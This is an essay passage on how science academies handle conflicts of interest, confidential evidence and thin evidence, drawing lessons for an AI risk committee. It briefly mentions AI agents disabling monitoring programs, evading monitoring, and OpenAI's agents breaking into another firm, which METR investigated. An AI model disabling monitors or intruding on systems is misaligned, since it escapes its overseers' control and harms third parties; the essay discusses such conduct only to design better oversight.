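The Academies tightened these rules after several disputes, including one over their 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. According to the report, the 20-member committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". Krimsky and Schwab searched patents, journal articles, CVs and news stories from 2012 to 2016 and found ten undisclosed financial conflicts among six members, all of which favoured the technology. Five of the six had research funding from companies with an interest in the crops, and five had patents or patent applications.

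Krimsky and Schwab used a stricter definition than the Academies did. They counted past ties as well as current ones, and they counted investments of any size, whereas the Academies at the time ignored holdings of $10,000 or less. The stricter definition made little difference, because none of the ten conflicts was a shareholding and five of the six members had a patent or company funding while they served on the committee.

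In reply, the National Academies (2017) said that every member had complied with their policy and called it "unfair and disingenuous" for the critics to apply their own idea of a conflict. They also said they had posted online who funded hundreds of the studies the report cited. But they didn't explain why the patents and grants on the critics' list were not conflicts.

A count of financial ties can't show whether they changed the findings, and some of these ties may have been weak. Research foundations owned several of the patents, though inventors can still earn royalties from them. The critics had ties of their own. Schwab worked for the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, and Krimsky was an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics. They disclosed these ties in their paper, so readers could take them into account. Readers of the crops report had no such list.

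The Academies soon accepted part of the criticism. In 2017 they decided to start noting members' potential financial conflicts in published reports, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that a wider revision was under way. The watchdog group POGO (2021) was still asking for stronger rules. Even the 2025 policy leaves a gap, since an unrestricted company grant may not have to be disclosed if the company awarded it on merit.

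Krimsky and Schwab also looked at the Academies' own funding. Three companies that sold engineered crops, Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, had each given the institution up to $5 million. The crops report listed the foundations and the government department that paid for the study, but did not mention these gifts.

### The Sackler gifts

A larger dispute about gifts became public in 2023. Between 2000 and 2017, members of the Sackler family gave the National Academy of Sciences about $19 million. Some of them had led Purdue Pharma, whose painkiller OxyContin helped start the American opioid crisis. During those years, the Academies advised the government on pain and opioids. In The New York Times' *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises Opioid Policy* (2023), the bioethicist Lisa Bero said that almost any policy would treat this as a conflict of interest.

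The dispute was also about committee members. Two panellists on a 2011 report on pain had significant financial ties to Purdue, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*, which reprints a New York Times story. The report estimated that 100 million Americans had chronic pain. The government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later put the number at 17 to 52 million, but by then drug companies had used the higher figure to promote opioids. An opioid panel formed in 2016 went ahead only after the Academies had replaced four members.

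The National Academies' *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) replied that the gifts never paid for a study of pain or opioids. It said the institution listed them in its annual treasurer's reports and stopped spending the money in 2019. The National Academy of Medicine (2023) added that the government's National Institutes of Health paid for the whole 2011 study. It said two health economists calculated the 100 million figure from a federal survey, and a 2008 international study produced a similar rate.

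None of these accounts contains evidence that the gifts changed a finding, but the gifts still did a lot of damage. More than 75 members of the Academies, including eight Nobel laureates, signed a letter demanding an explanation. Two of the people who wrote it had warned senior officials about the money in 2017. The Academy also had difficulty getting rid of the money because the gifts came with legal restrictions. In April 2024 it asked a court for permission to remove the Sackler name and use the funds for other work, according to the National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court's Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024).

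### Specialists who can talk but not vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes working groups to judge whether a substance or activity can cause cancer. The members can't have conflicts of interest, but IARC also admits a few "invited specialists" who have a conflict and whose knowledge the group needs (IARC, 2019).

Specialists can take part in the discussions and help draft the section on how people are exposed to the substance, but they may not write about the cancer evidence, join in the evaluation or chair a session. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes every participant's name and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can report undisclosed interests.

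The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complains that IARC admits experts from outside academia and research institutes only as observers, apparently because IARC assumes they all have conflicts of interest. The Council has an obvious stake in this, but it's right that an expert's employer is a poor guide to whether they have a conflict. The six members of the crops committee who had conflicts all worked at universities.

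IARC's arrangement works best when the specialist's knowledge can be separated from the judgement. A manufacturer's chemist can explain how workers come into contact with a solvent without discussing whether it causes tumours. This separation is harder with AI. A company engineer explaining why an AI agent disabled a monitoring program has to describe how the company trained the agent and which explanations its staff ruled out, which comes close to telling the committee how worried to be. The committee could ask the engineer to describe the test and ask someone else to interpret it. IARC does something similar when it has someone unconnected to a study lead the discussion of it.

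### Engineers as full members

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and aerosol sprays. Its technical panel, which made industry engineers full members, is the best example of company experts helping to regulate their own industry.

Earlier studies had also consulted industry, but their estimates of how far CFC use could be cut proved too low. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee, which included a few industry experts, put the maximum at 50%. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the world had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% within 15 years of the treaty.

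The main difference was what the companies wanted. In 1979, a company that admitted it could manage without CFCs would have invited regulation. When the panel started work in late 1988, the treaty already required a 50% cut and many people were calling for deeper cuts. Companies that used CFCs needed substitutes quickly, and the panel let their engineers work on the problem with competitors' engineers, with protection from antitrust law. Participants also learned which products would soon be in demand and enjoyed the respect of their peers.

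The organisers chose members whose interests conflicted. Companies selling substitutes wanted a fast transition, while companies that had to buy them would bear the cost if it went too fast. Members knew enough about each other's technology to catch exaggerations. The panel excluded experts from the companies that produced CFCs until 1990, after the first assessment, because negotiators distrusted these companies after years of obstruction.

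CFCs may have been easier to replace than people thought, but the panel's weaker work also fits an explanation based on companies' incentives. Issues in Science and Technology reports that when companies believed they could block further controls, few took part seriously and the reports were technically poor. Participants held back information when a judgement could bring one company a large gain or loss.

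The committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide, faced this danger regularly. It judged governments' requests to keep using the chemical where no alternative was practical, so its decisions could affect particular businesses. Members with a financial or professional interest in a request had to stay out of all discussion of it, according to a background note by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) records that the treaty's parties were reviewing the committee's membership and conflict-of-interest forms that year.

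Under the panel's later rules, in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*, a member with a conflict of interest may have to stay out of just the decision, or out of the discussion too, but can still answer colleagues' questions. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from their employers. They may keep an interest secret to protect commercial information, but they must then stay out of all work on related topics. The panel also leaves policy to governments, which gives companies less reason to use it for lobbying.

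### Would AI companies cooperate?

AI companies have some of the same reasons to take part. They share technical problems, such as how to monitor thousands of agents at once, and a disaster at one company could lead to regulation of them all.

But AI developers don't face anything like the treaty's 50% cut. No law requires them to reduce the risk of losing control by a set amount, so a company can keep its knowledge to itself and lose little. A government could change this by requiring developers to show, before they release a powerful system, that they can reliably stop it. Companies that couldn't yet do so would then have a reason to lend the panel their best engineers.

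AI developers also have more in common with the companies that made CFCs than with those that used them. They compete with each other, but all of them benefit if a committee decides that the risk is small, so competition won't expose a mistake that suits the whole industry. An academy could add members from insurers, banks and companies that sell monitoring tools, whose interests are different. But few of these people have worked on frontier AI, so they might not notice when a developer exaggerates.

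The ozone panel is therefore a good model for studying which safeguards are practical and what they would cost. It is a poor model for estimating how likely a catastrophe is, because the developers' interests are too similar. It is also a poor model for judging whether one company's system is safe to release, because that would resemble the methyl bromide cases, with far more money involved.

### Employees who may be afraid to speak

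Employees may also hold back because they fear losing their jobs. Suppose an AI company fires several safety researchers who have been talking to an outside evaluator. The company says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and the researchers say it punished them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders might not be able to tell whether the researchers or the company are right, but either way a committee would struggle to get balanced evidence from the remaining staff. Employees who believe the researchers may avoid criticising their company at all, and even those who believe the company may be unsure what they are allowed to tell an outsider. Staff with reassuring evidence have less to fear from speaking, so the evidence the committee heard would be too favourable.

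The National Academies' procedures give witnesses little protection. Witnesses normally speak in open sessions, and anyone can request their written submissions. Before taking evidence, an academy could ask each company to state in writing what its staff may discuss and to promise not to punish them for discussing it. If a company refused, the academy could publish the refusal.

### Four roles for company staff

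| Role | What the person does | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Helps write and approve the findings | The committee always has an expert to ask | Readers dismiss the whole report |
| Non-voting specialist | Joins technical discussions | Committee gets the knowledge without giving a vote | The best-informed person steers the discussion |
| Witness | Answers questions in public | Everyone knows what the company told the committee | The witness says only what the employer likes |
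| Reviewer | Comments on the draft | Technical mistakes come to light before release | The company sees the findings early and can press for changes |

In a study of loss of control, most company staff should be witnesses. The committee could question people from several companies on the same points, and independent experts could challenge their answers in public.

Non-voting specialists would be useful where a short hearing isn't enough, for example when members need to understand how a company tests its agents. An American academy could not copy IARC's arrangement exactly, because the rules on open sessions would probably require the specialist to leave before private deliberations began.

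Review by company staff is risky because the National Academies publish reviewers' names but not their comments, so readers couldn't tell whether a company's reviewer had corrected a fact or softened a conclusion. An academy could send each company only the passages that describe its own systems, ask for factual corrections, and publish the replies.

Full committee membership for industry experts makes sense mainly in a study of practical safeguards. Even then, the committee should include people from rival companies, and most members should have no stake in any AI developer.

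### Shares, former jobs and grants

Shares are the most serious kind of tie, because their value can depend on what the committee recommends. Suppose a member owns $2 million of shares in an AI company, and the committee is considering a rule that would lower the company's value by 5%. The member would lose $100,000 if the government adopted the rule. Someone who owned just under $15,000 of shares, the National Academies' threshold, would lose less than $750. The member with $2 million should sell the shares or stay off the committee, because disclosing them wouldn't remove the temptation to oppose the rule. The exemption for diversified funds is sensible, since otherwise hardly anyone with a pension could serve.

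Former employees are often the best substitute for current ones. They no longer have a boss at the company to please, and five years of disclosure lets readers judge what loyalty or resentment might remain. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and those who kept their shares should count as shareholders. Some may hope to return to the industry. Under the ozone panel's rules, a pending job application is a current interest, but the mere possibility of applying is not. IARC asks its members to avoid paid consulting related to the substances under review until it has published the full volume. An AI committee could ask its members not to work for or advise a developer until its report is out.

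Grants from charitable foundations need different treatment. A foundation that wants stricter rules for AI may have no money at stake, so its grants create a risk of bias rather than an ordinary financial conflict. A researcher who depends on one foundation may still hesitate to contradict it. Open Philanthropy both funded the study that paired sceptics with worried participants and recommended many of the people in it, which shows how much influence one funder can have in a small field. An AI committee should disclose all of its members' major research funders, including those that the National Academies exempt, and any companies that give its academic members free computing time or early access to their systems.

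Gifts to the academy itself can create a conflict of interest that members can't remove by selling shares or withdrawing. There has already been a dispute over donors to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The National Academies get about 70% of their budget from federal funds, but according to Artdaily, their private donors include Google, which develops frontier AI. The Sackler gifts were in the treasurer's reports for years, but few people reading a study of pain would have thought to look there. An academy could list all gifts from AI companies and their major shareholders at the front of any report on AI.

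## How can a committee judge evidence that companies or governments keep secret?

Company staff can explain their work in public, but the documents and test results behind it may be confidential. Academies have had this problem before, mostly with government agencies. Two National Academies studies on terrorism show how a committee can use secret evidence and how much trouble its owner can cause.

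### Evidence that arrived after the report was finished

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI's laboratory work pointed to a flask at an army research institute. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had acted alone. Ivins died in July 2008 before being charged, so no court tested the evidence. That year the FBI asked for an independent review of its science.

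The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that the FBI supplied about 9,000 pages without explaining why its laboratories had run each analysis, and that the same set of samples often had several code numbers. Officials deflected some scientific questions as intrusions into the criminal case. They never put their scientific conclusions in writing, although the committee asked repeatedly, and their briefings differed from what the Justice Department published.

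In November 2010, after receiving the final report for a security review, the FBI told the Academies that it had more relevant material. The committee received another 641 pages and met once more. It learned about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax. Some samples showed inconsistent signs of DNA from the strain in the letters. The committee added a finding about this and called for a fuller review that would include the classified documents.

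Nothing in the committee's account suggests that the FBI chose the timing to influence the findings. But anyone who sees a committee's conclusions before deciding what else to hand over could choose only evidence that helps their case. An AI committee could ask each company to confirm in writing, before drafting starts, that it has supplied everything on an agreed list. The report could then give the date of anything that arrived later.

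The committee warned that it had judged only the material it received and that other relevant material might exist. It had not seen the classified papers of the FBI's senior advisers, because it wanted its whole report to be public. Its main conclusion, as the National Research Council summarised it, was that the available science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found the link to the flask weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Both conclusions are about the evidence the committee had, so they would still be true if the FBI's remaining files proved that Ivins was guilty.

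### Authors who could not answer their critics

Nuclear fuel leaves a reactor so hot that it has to cool in a pool of water for about five years before operators can move it to a dry cask. After the attacks of September 2001, a group of independent scientists warned that terrorists could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". Congress asked the Academies for a classified report within six months and a public version within a year. The result was the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006).

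The 15 members heard most of their evidence in closed sessions because much of it was classified. They delivered the secret report in July 2004, about five months after their first meeting. The argument over the public version took longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was in an awkward position because it helped pay for the study, the study was examining its rules, and it decided what the public could read.

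*Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* (Wald, 2005) reported that the regulator's main objection was "aggregation". The draft contained no secret facts, but the regulator feared that terrorists could learn something useful by combining its facts. This objection is hard to rebut because someone could raise it against almost any detailed report.

In March 2005 the Academy took the unusual step of sending its version of the report to members of Congress. A few days later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) sent lawmakers a response in which it called some of the committee's scenarios "unreasonable". The Commission also rejected what it described as a finding that moving fuel out of the pools earlier would be prudent. The Academy's executive officer said the response misrepresented the report. An author and two peer reviewers agreed but couldn't explain what was wrong because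 the report was still secret.

The two sides reached agreement on 30 March, about seven months after their talks began, and the public version came out a week later. Diaz (2005), the regulator's chairman, expressed regret for the delay. According to NEI Magazine, the committee had said only that the regulator might conclude, after studying each plant, that earlier transfers would be prudent at some of them. For three weeks, the regulator had been able to criticise a stronger claim than the committee had made, while those who knew what the text said were not free to quote it.

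The committee could not obtain all the information it wanted, including details of the attack that nuclear plants must be able to resist. It also concluded that secrecy was making the pools less safe, because the regulator had trouble telling the companies that ran the pools what it knew about their weaknesses. AI companies could have a similar problem if one of them learns how its agents evade monitoring and doesn't tell the others.

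### What an AI committee could copy

A committee that needs secret evidence should choose members who can get access to it. Another Academies panel, which studied the transport of nuclear waste, could not fully consider terrorism because some members lacked security clearances, according to the Las Vegas Sun. EPOnline's *Nuclear Waste Transport Considered Safe; Challenges Remain* (2006) reports that the panel had to recommend a separate study of security. For company secrets, members would probably sign confidentiality agreements instead of getting clearances. They should insist on a right to reply if the company discusses the evidence in public.

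The committee could put sensitive details in a secret annex for officials. The public version of the spent fuel study contained every finding and recommendation from the classified one, though the Council had slightly reworded some. An AI committee should promise before it starts that its public report will be as complete. It should also agree on a deadline for the security review and on a neutral person to settle disputes, so that a company can't delay the report by objecting to one paragraph after another.

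The public also needs to know what a committee's review left out. The spent fuel committee listed subjects it had not examined in depth, such as how guards would respond to an attack, and the anthrax committee described the material it had not seen. Neither gave readers a systematic way to tell which conclusions depended on hidden evidence. The AI evaluator METR has come closer to providing one.

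### What METR could see and say

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

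METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

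Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their own AI R&D. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

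This access also let METR compare two versions of the same document. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the company's central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Someone who had read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe at the time, but METR thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

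METR had less freedom at OpenAI, where it investigated a break-in by the company's AI agents at another firm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Three investigators spent six days on the premises and answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the report except the general scope and terms of the work.

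The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. At first they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To test whether it was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An academy's committee could use the same method whenever a company holds two sets of records that ought to match.

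METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a painful investigation might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It said this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. Its reviews can still be harsh. In May 2026 it wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An academy's committee has less reason to worry about being invited back, because it disbands when its work is done.

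### Company secrets and the public file

A company that gives a National Academies committee details of how it trains its models might worry that competitors will request them from the public access file. Trade secrets are exempt, but the company may not be sure that an embarrassing test result counts as one. If the academy interprets the exemption broadly, companies will share more, but critics will have little evidence to check the committee's findings against.

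The anthrax study suggests delayed disclosure as a compromise. The FBI's documents were exempt from disclosure while the committee worked, but under the contract they went into the public file when the report came out. An AI company is unlikely to agree to release its documents that soon. But Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and such information becomes less useful to them as they catch up. A contract could therefore open the material two years after the report unless the company shows that it would still help a competitor. Details that could help someone misuse AI might have to stay secret for longer.

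### Four ways to get at the evidence

A company could let committee members read documents in a secure room without taking copies. Members would see the evidence first-hand, but reading takes time, and they are unpaid and have other jobs. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks. At OpenAI, the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to analyse it, and they caught the model making mistakes. A reading room is better suited to a few decisive documents, such as the private version of a risk report. The academy's lawyers would have to decide whether documents that members read but never keep belong in the public file.

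An outside evaluator could instead examine the data, report to the committee and answer its questions. The committee should decide what the evaluator investigates, because an evaluator who lets the company set the scope may never reach the most important questions. The committee should also ask whether the company had a good reason to withhold each piece of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the non-public evidence behind its February 2026 report. The academy should pay all the evaluator's costs, including the cost of computing that companies now provide free.

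An easier method is to send every developer the same written questions and publish the answers. For example, the committee could ask how often the developer's newest model disabled a monitoring program in tests. Developers could decline to answer, but the report would say which ones did. If four developers gave a figure and a fifth refused, the fifth would be under pressure to explain why. The weakness of this method is that nobody checks whether the answers are true.

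Academies can't force anyone to answer. The FBI's anthrax investigation involved 5,750 grand jury subpoenas, but the committee that reviewed it could only ask the FBI for documents. Powerful allies can help. At least two members of Congress wrote to the nuclear regulator about the delayed spent fuel report before the regulator and the academy reached agreement. A government could also require AI companies to give an academy's evaluator access. That requirement would prevent refusals, but employees might become more careful about what they put in writing.

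A committee without such powers should start with public questions, because they take little effort and the answers show where the gaps are. It could then send an evaluator to examine the most important answers, and let a few members use a reading room to check the documents the evaluator relied on.

### How far to trust a finding without its evidence

Suppose a reader thinks a company's safeguard has a 50% chance of working. An evaluator who gives the right verdict 90% of the time sees all the test data and reports that the safeguard works. The reader should now be 90% confident that it does, even if the company removes all the evidence from the published report.

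Now suppose the company shows the evaluator only its better tests, so that the evaluator approves half of the safeguards that don't work. Out of 100 safeguards, the evaluator approves 45 of the 50 that work and 25 of the 50 that fail. Only 45 of the 70 approved safeguards work, so the same favourable report justifies just 64% confidence. A committee should therefore push harder for its evaluator to see all the evidence than for permission to publish it.

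In practice, nobody knows that an evaluator is right 90% of the time, and hidden evidence makes mistakes harder to discover. A finding based on such evidence can justify a modest precaution or a closer look, but it is a poor basis for declaring a powerful AI system safe, since one undetected error could cause serious harm.

The committee can reduce the need for trust by stating what the public evidence supports on its own. In METR's case, the published analyses of test scores gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is close to its overall range of 1.3 to 3. Someone who distrusts METR's reading of the hidden evidence can therefore still accept that Anthropic has probably sped up. The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up requires more trust, because test scores can't show whether people or AI systems did the work.

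## What have academies said when evidence was thin and the possible harm was vast?

The committees on anthrax and spent fuel lacked evidence because other people held it. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist, because the disaster a government fears has never happened. Since the 1970s, academies have advised on several such dangers, including genetically altered bacteria and the effects of nuclear war on the climate.

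### A pause that the researchers asked for

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium *E. coli*, where the genes still worked, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Several scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers.

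Time's *Doomsday* reports that the Academy handed the problem back to the molecular biologists by choosing one of them, Paul Berg, to lead its committee. Berg had given up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, and was shocked to learn that other scientists were planning the same thing.

In July 1974, the committee's 11 members published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only for careful thought.

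The committee had almost no data, and wrote that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It reasoned from what was known about *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A dangerous new gene might therefore spread widely. The committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, to oversee experiments to measure the hazard. It also called for an international meeting early the next year.

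The request was easy to comply with because it was narrow. Researchers could tell whether their own experiment was on the list, and the pause would last only until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. The committee was also asking its own members to make a sacrifice, since Cohen, Boyer and two other signatories had done some of the work that the letter cited.

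But the committee was made up of researchers, and its letter proposed a meeting of "involved scientists". Nobody else had a say, including the technicians who would handle the bacteria and the people who lived near the laboratories.

### From a pause to graded containment

The February 1975 meeting at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Nearly all participants accepted that each experiment needed both physical containment, such as sealed equipment, and biological containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They voted on a provisional statement, which the organisers then revised. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the revised version in May, according to the Academy's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA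 Molecules* (1975).

Biologists needed less knowledge to grade the precautions than to estimate the risk. Nobody could say how likely an altered bacterium was to cause an epidemic, but biologists could agree that genes from a cancer virus were more worrying than genes that bacteria already exchange in nature.

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it meant the meeting dealt with accidents and had little to offer a government worried about deliberate misuse.

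The NIH issued rules based on the Asilomar statement in 1976 and began to relax them in the late 1970s, as experiments and experience failed to reveal the feared harm. The reference article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's guidelines as the model for the NIH's current ones, but adds that the meeting's broader implications remain controversial. The later safety record doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because scientists in 1974 had to choose between delaying a few types of experiment for some months and taking a risk nobody had measured.

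### A war invented for the purpose of calculation

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. The following year, five scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that the smoke could block enough sunlight to keep land below freezing for months, which they called "nuclear winter". *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes the fierce argument that followed among scientists and policymakers.

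By then the US Department of Defense had already asked the Academies to assess the question. The result was the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The 18 committee members included Birks and two of the five scientists who made the 1983 calculation, as well as two retired admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The committee's task covered only the atmosphere, leaving out radioactive fallout and the effects on living things.

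Nobody could know how a nuclear war would be fought, so the committee set a baseline scenario and asked what would follow from it. In this scenario, the two sides used about half the world's arsenal, or 6,500 megatons. They exploded 1,500 megatons at ground level, which raised dust, and 5,000 megatons in the air. Of the 5,000 megatons exploded in the air, 1,500 hit targets in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas and set them on fire. The committee did not present this as the most likely war.

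They then had to estimate the smoke. George Carrier, the committee's chairman, later gave a simplified version of the calculation. Carrier (1986), in *Nuclear Winter*, multiplied four quantities and compared the highest plausible value of each with the lowest:

| Quantity | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Fuel in the burning areas | at least 2 |
| Share of the fuel that burns | at least 2 |
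| Share of burned fuel that becomes smoke | at least 3 |
| Share of smoke that stays as fine particles | at least 3 |
| All four together | at least 36 |

The committee's own range was similar, from 20 million to 650 million tons of fine smoke, with a baseline of 180 million tons. The ends of such a range are unlikely, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would usually cancel out, and a more typical spread would be about sixfold. (This figure comes from adding the squares of the factors' logarithms, taking the square root and converting back.) Readers can therefore learn from the range which amounts are physically plausible, but not how likely each one is.

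Climate models suggested that a summer war on this scale could cool the interiors of northern continents by 10 to 25°C, and coasts by much less. A winter war might change temperatures there very little. Carrier called these results "definitely not predictions", because nobody had observed an atmosphere with that much smoke to check the models against.

### Why the committee published numbers anyway

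Some reviewers thought readers would misinterpret any figures, however carefully the committee qualified them. A few suggested that the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee disagreed, and its reasons appear in a summary that Knox (1984) sent to colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*. With so much at stake, it might be unwise to wait for a strong case, and people might take a report without conclusions as proof that the danger was imaginary. Calculating also showed which uncertainties mattered most, and therefore what to study next.

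The committee's main conclusion was that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone. It gave no odds, but it said the effects might be mild if one or more of the uncertain quantities lay near the less severe end of its range, or if the committee had overlooked something that would reduce the damage.

Some of the committee's other findings were useful even without a reliable temperature forecast. The amount of smoke depended more on whether cities burned than on the total power of the explosions, so a war that used a small fraction of the arsenal against city centres could produce nearly as much smoke as the baseline case. The committee counted large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts neither for nor against its conclusion, because the dust they put into the air was a poor guide to the effects of soot, which absorbs much more sunlight.

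The committee had good reason to be modest, because the Academies had not recognised the importance of smoke when they studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war in 1975. A range based on known mechanisms leaves out the effects of any that are still undiscovered.

Knox was relieved that the report was as good as it was, but thought it played down the uncertainty about smoke from forests and cities. Early Pentagon research supported this complaint. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) reports that analysts studied fires around 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and found 30 to almost 300 times less smoke than the 1983 calculation had assumed. The research did not cover burning cities, but it shows how far apart two estimates of the same quantity could be.

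Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger praised the committee's treatment of uncertainty and concluded that American nuclear policy was already sound. He argued that a possible nuclear winter made it even more important to deter war, which was the policy's aim. Supporters of disarmament could have cited the same finding. GAO also found no consensus that policy needed to change. The committee could have made its advice harder to fit into existing plans by comparing how much smoke attacks on different targets would produce, though it was not asked to do so.

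### The same question forty years later

In a law for the 2021 fiscal year, Congress asked the National Academies to study the subject again. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), described four scenarios, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It traced how the weapons could start fires, how smoke from the fires could change the climate, and how that could affect ecosystems and then society. At every step it listed what scientists did not know.

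The committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect any scenario to an outcome. It explained that uncertainties accumulate along the chain from scenario to outcome and are especially large where the results depend on human behaviour. The National Academies called it a paradox that policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is greatest.

The case for this caution is stronger than it was in 1985, because studies now give conflicting results. Most recent studies found that even a regional war between India and Pakistan would have global effects, but Scouras and colleagues note that one from Los Alamos found negligible effects on the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at weapons laboratories have generally doubted them. Ross suspects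 that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons shapes their scientists' judgement, but acknowledges that many of the uncertainties are real.

Even so, the published studies agree on more than the committee's caution might suggest. Ross reports that they largely accept that the planet would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere. They disagree about whether that much soot would reach it. The committee could have grouped the published temperature estimates by how much soot each study assumed, much as the IPCC later showed separate projections for different methods of estimating ice loss. Governments could then have seen that most of the dispute was about how much soot fires would send that high.

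The 1985 report's numbers were rough, but it was more useful than the 2025 report to someone who had to make a decision. The 2025 report is a better guide for planning research, but it doesn't rank its many recommendations. A reader who wants to know whether 150 warheads could ruin harvests on another continent won't find even a tentative range in it. The 1985 committee had feared that people would be reassured if they were given no estimate.

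Academies can't assume that anyone will fill the gaps in evidence they identify. Many of the gaps the committee identified in 1985 were still listed in 2025, including how much soot large fires produce, how high it rises and how quickly rain removes it. The Pentagon paid for more research in the 1980s, but Scouras and colleagues report that the field had almost died out by the end of the Cold War.

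### Warming, nuclear risk and mirror life

In 1979 a National Research Council group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. One team's model gave about 2°C and another's about 4°C. The group widened this range by half a degree at each end and published an estimate of 1.5 to 4.5°C. It also searched for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and reported finding none.

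The IPCC was still using the same range in 2013, although Charney's group had based it on only two models and a round margin for error. The group could check whether the models' results made physical sense, because both models had to obey the same well-tested laws about heat and the movement of air.

The Academies were more cautious in a recent study of how to analyse the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The committee's job was to judge the methods rather than estimate a probability. Judging methods is a sensible first step when experts don't trust each other's estimates. A committee on AI could similarly review the methods companies use to argue that a system is safe, before anyone asks it how safe the system is.

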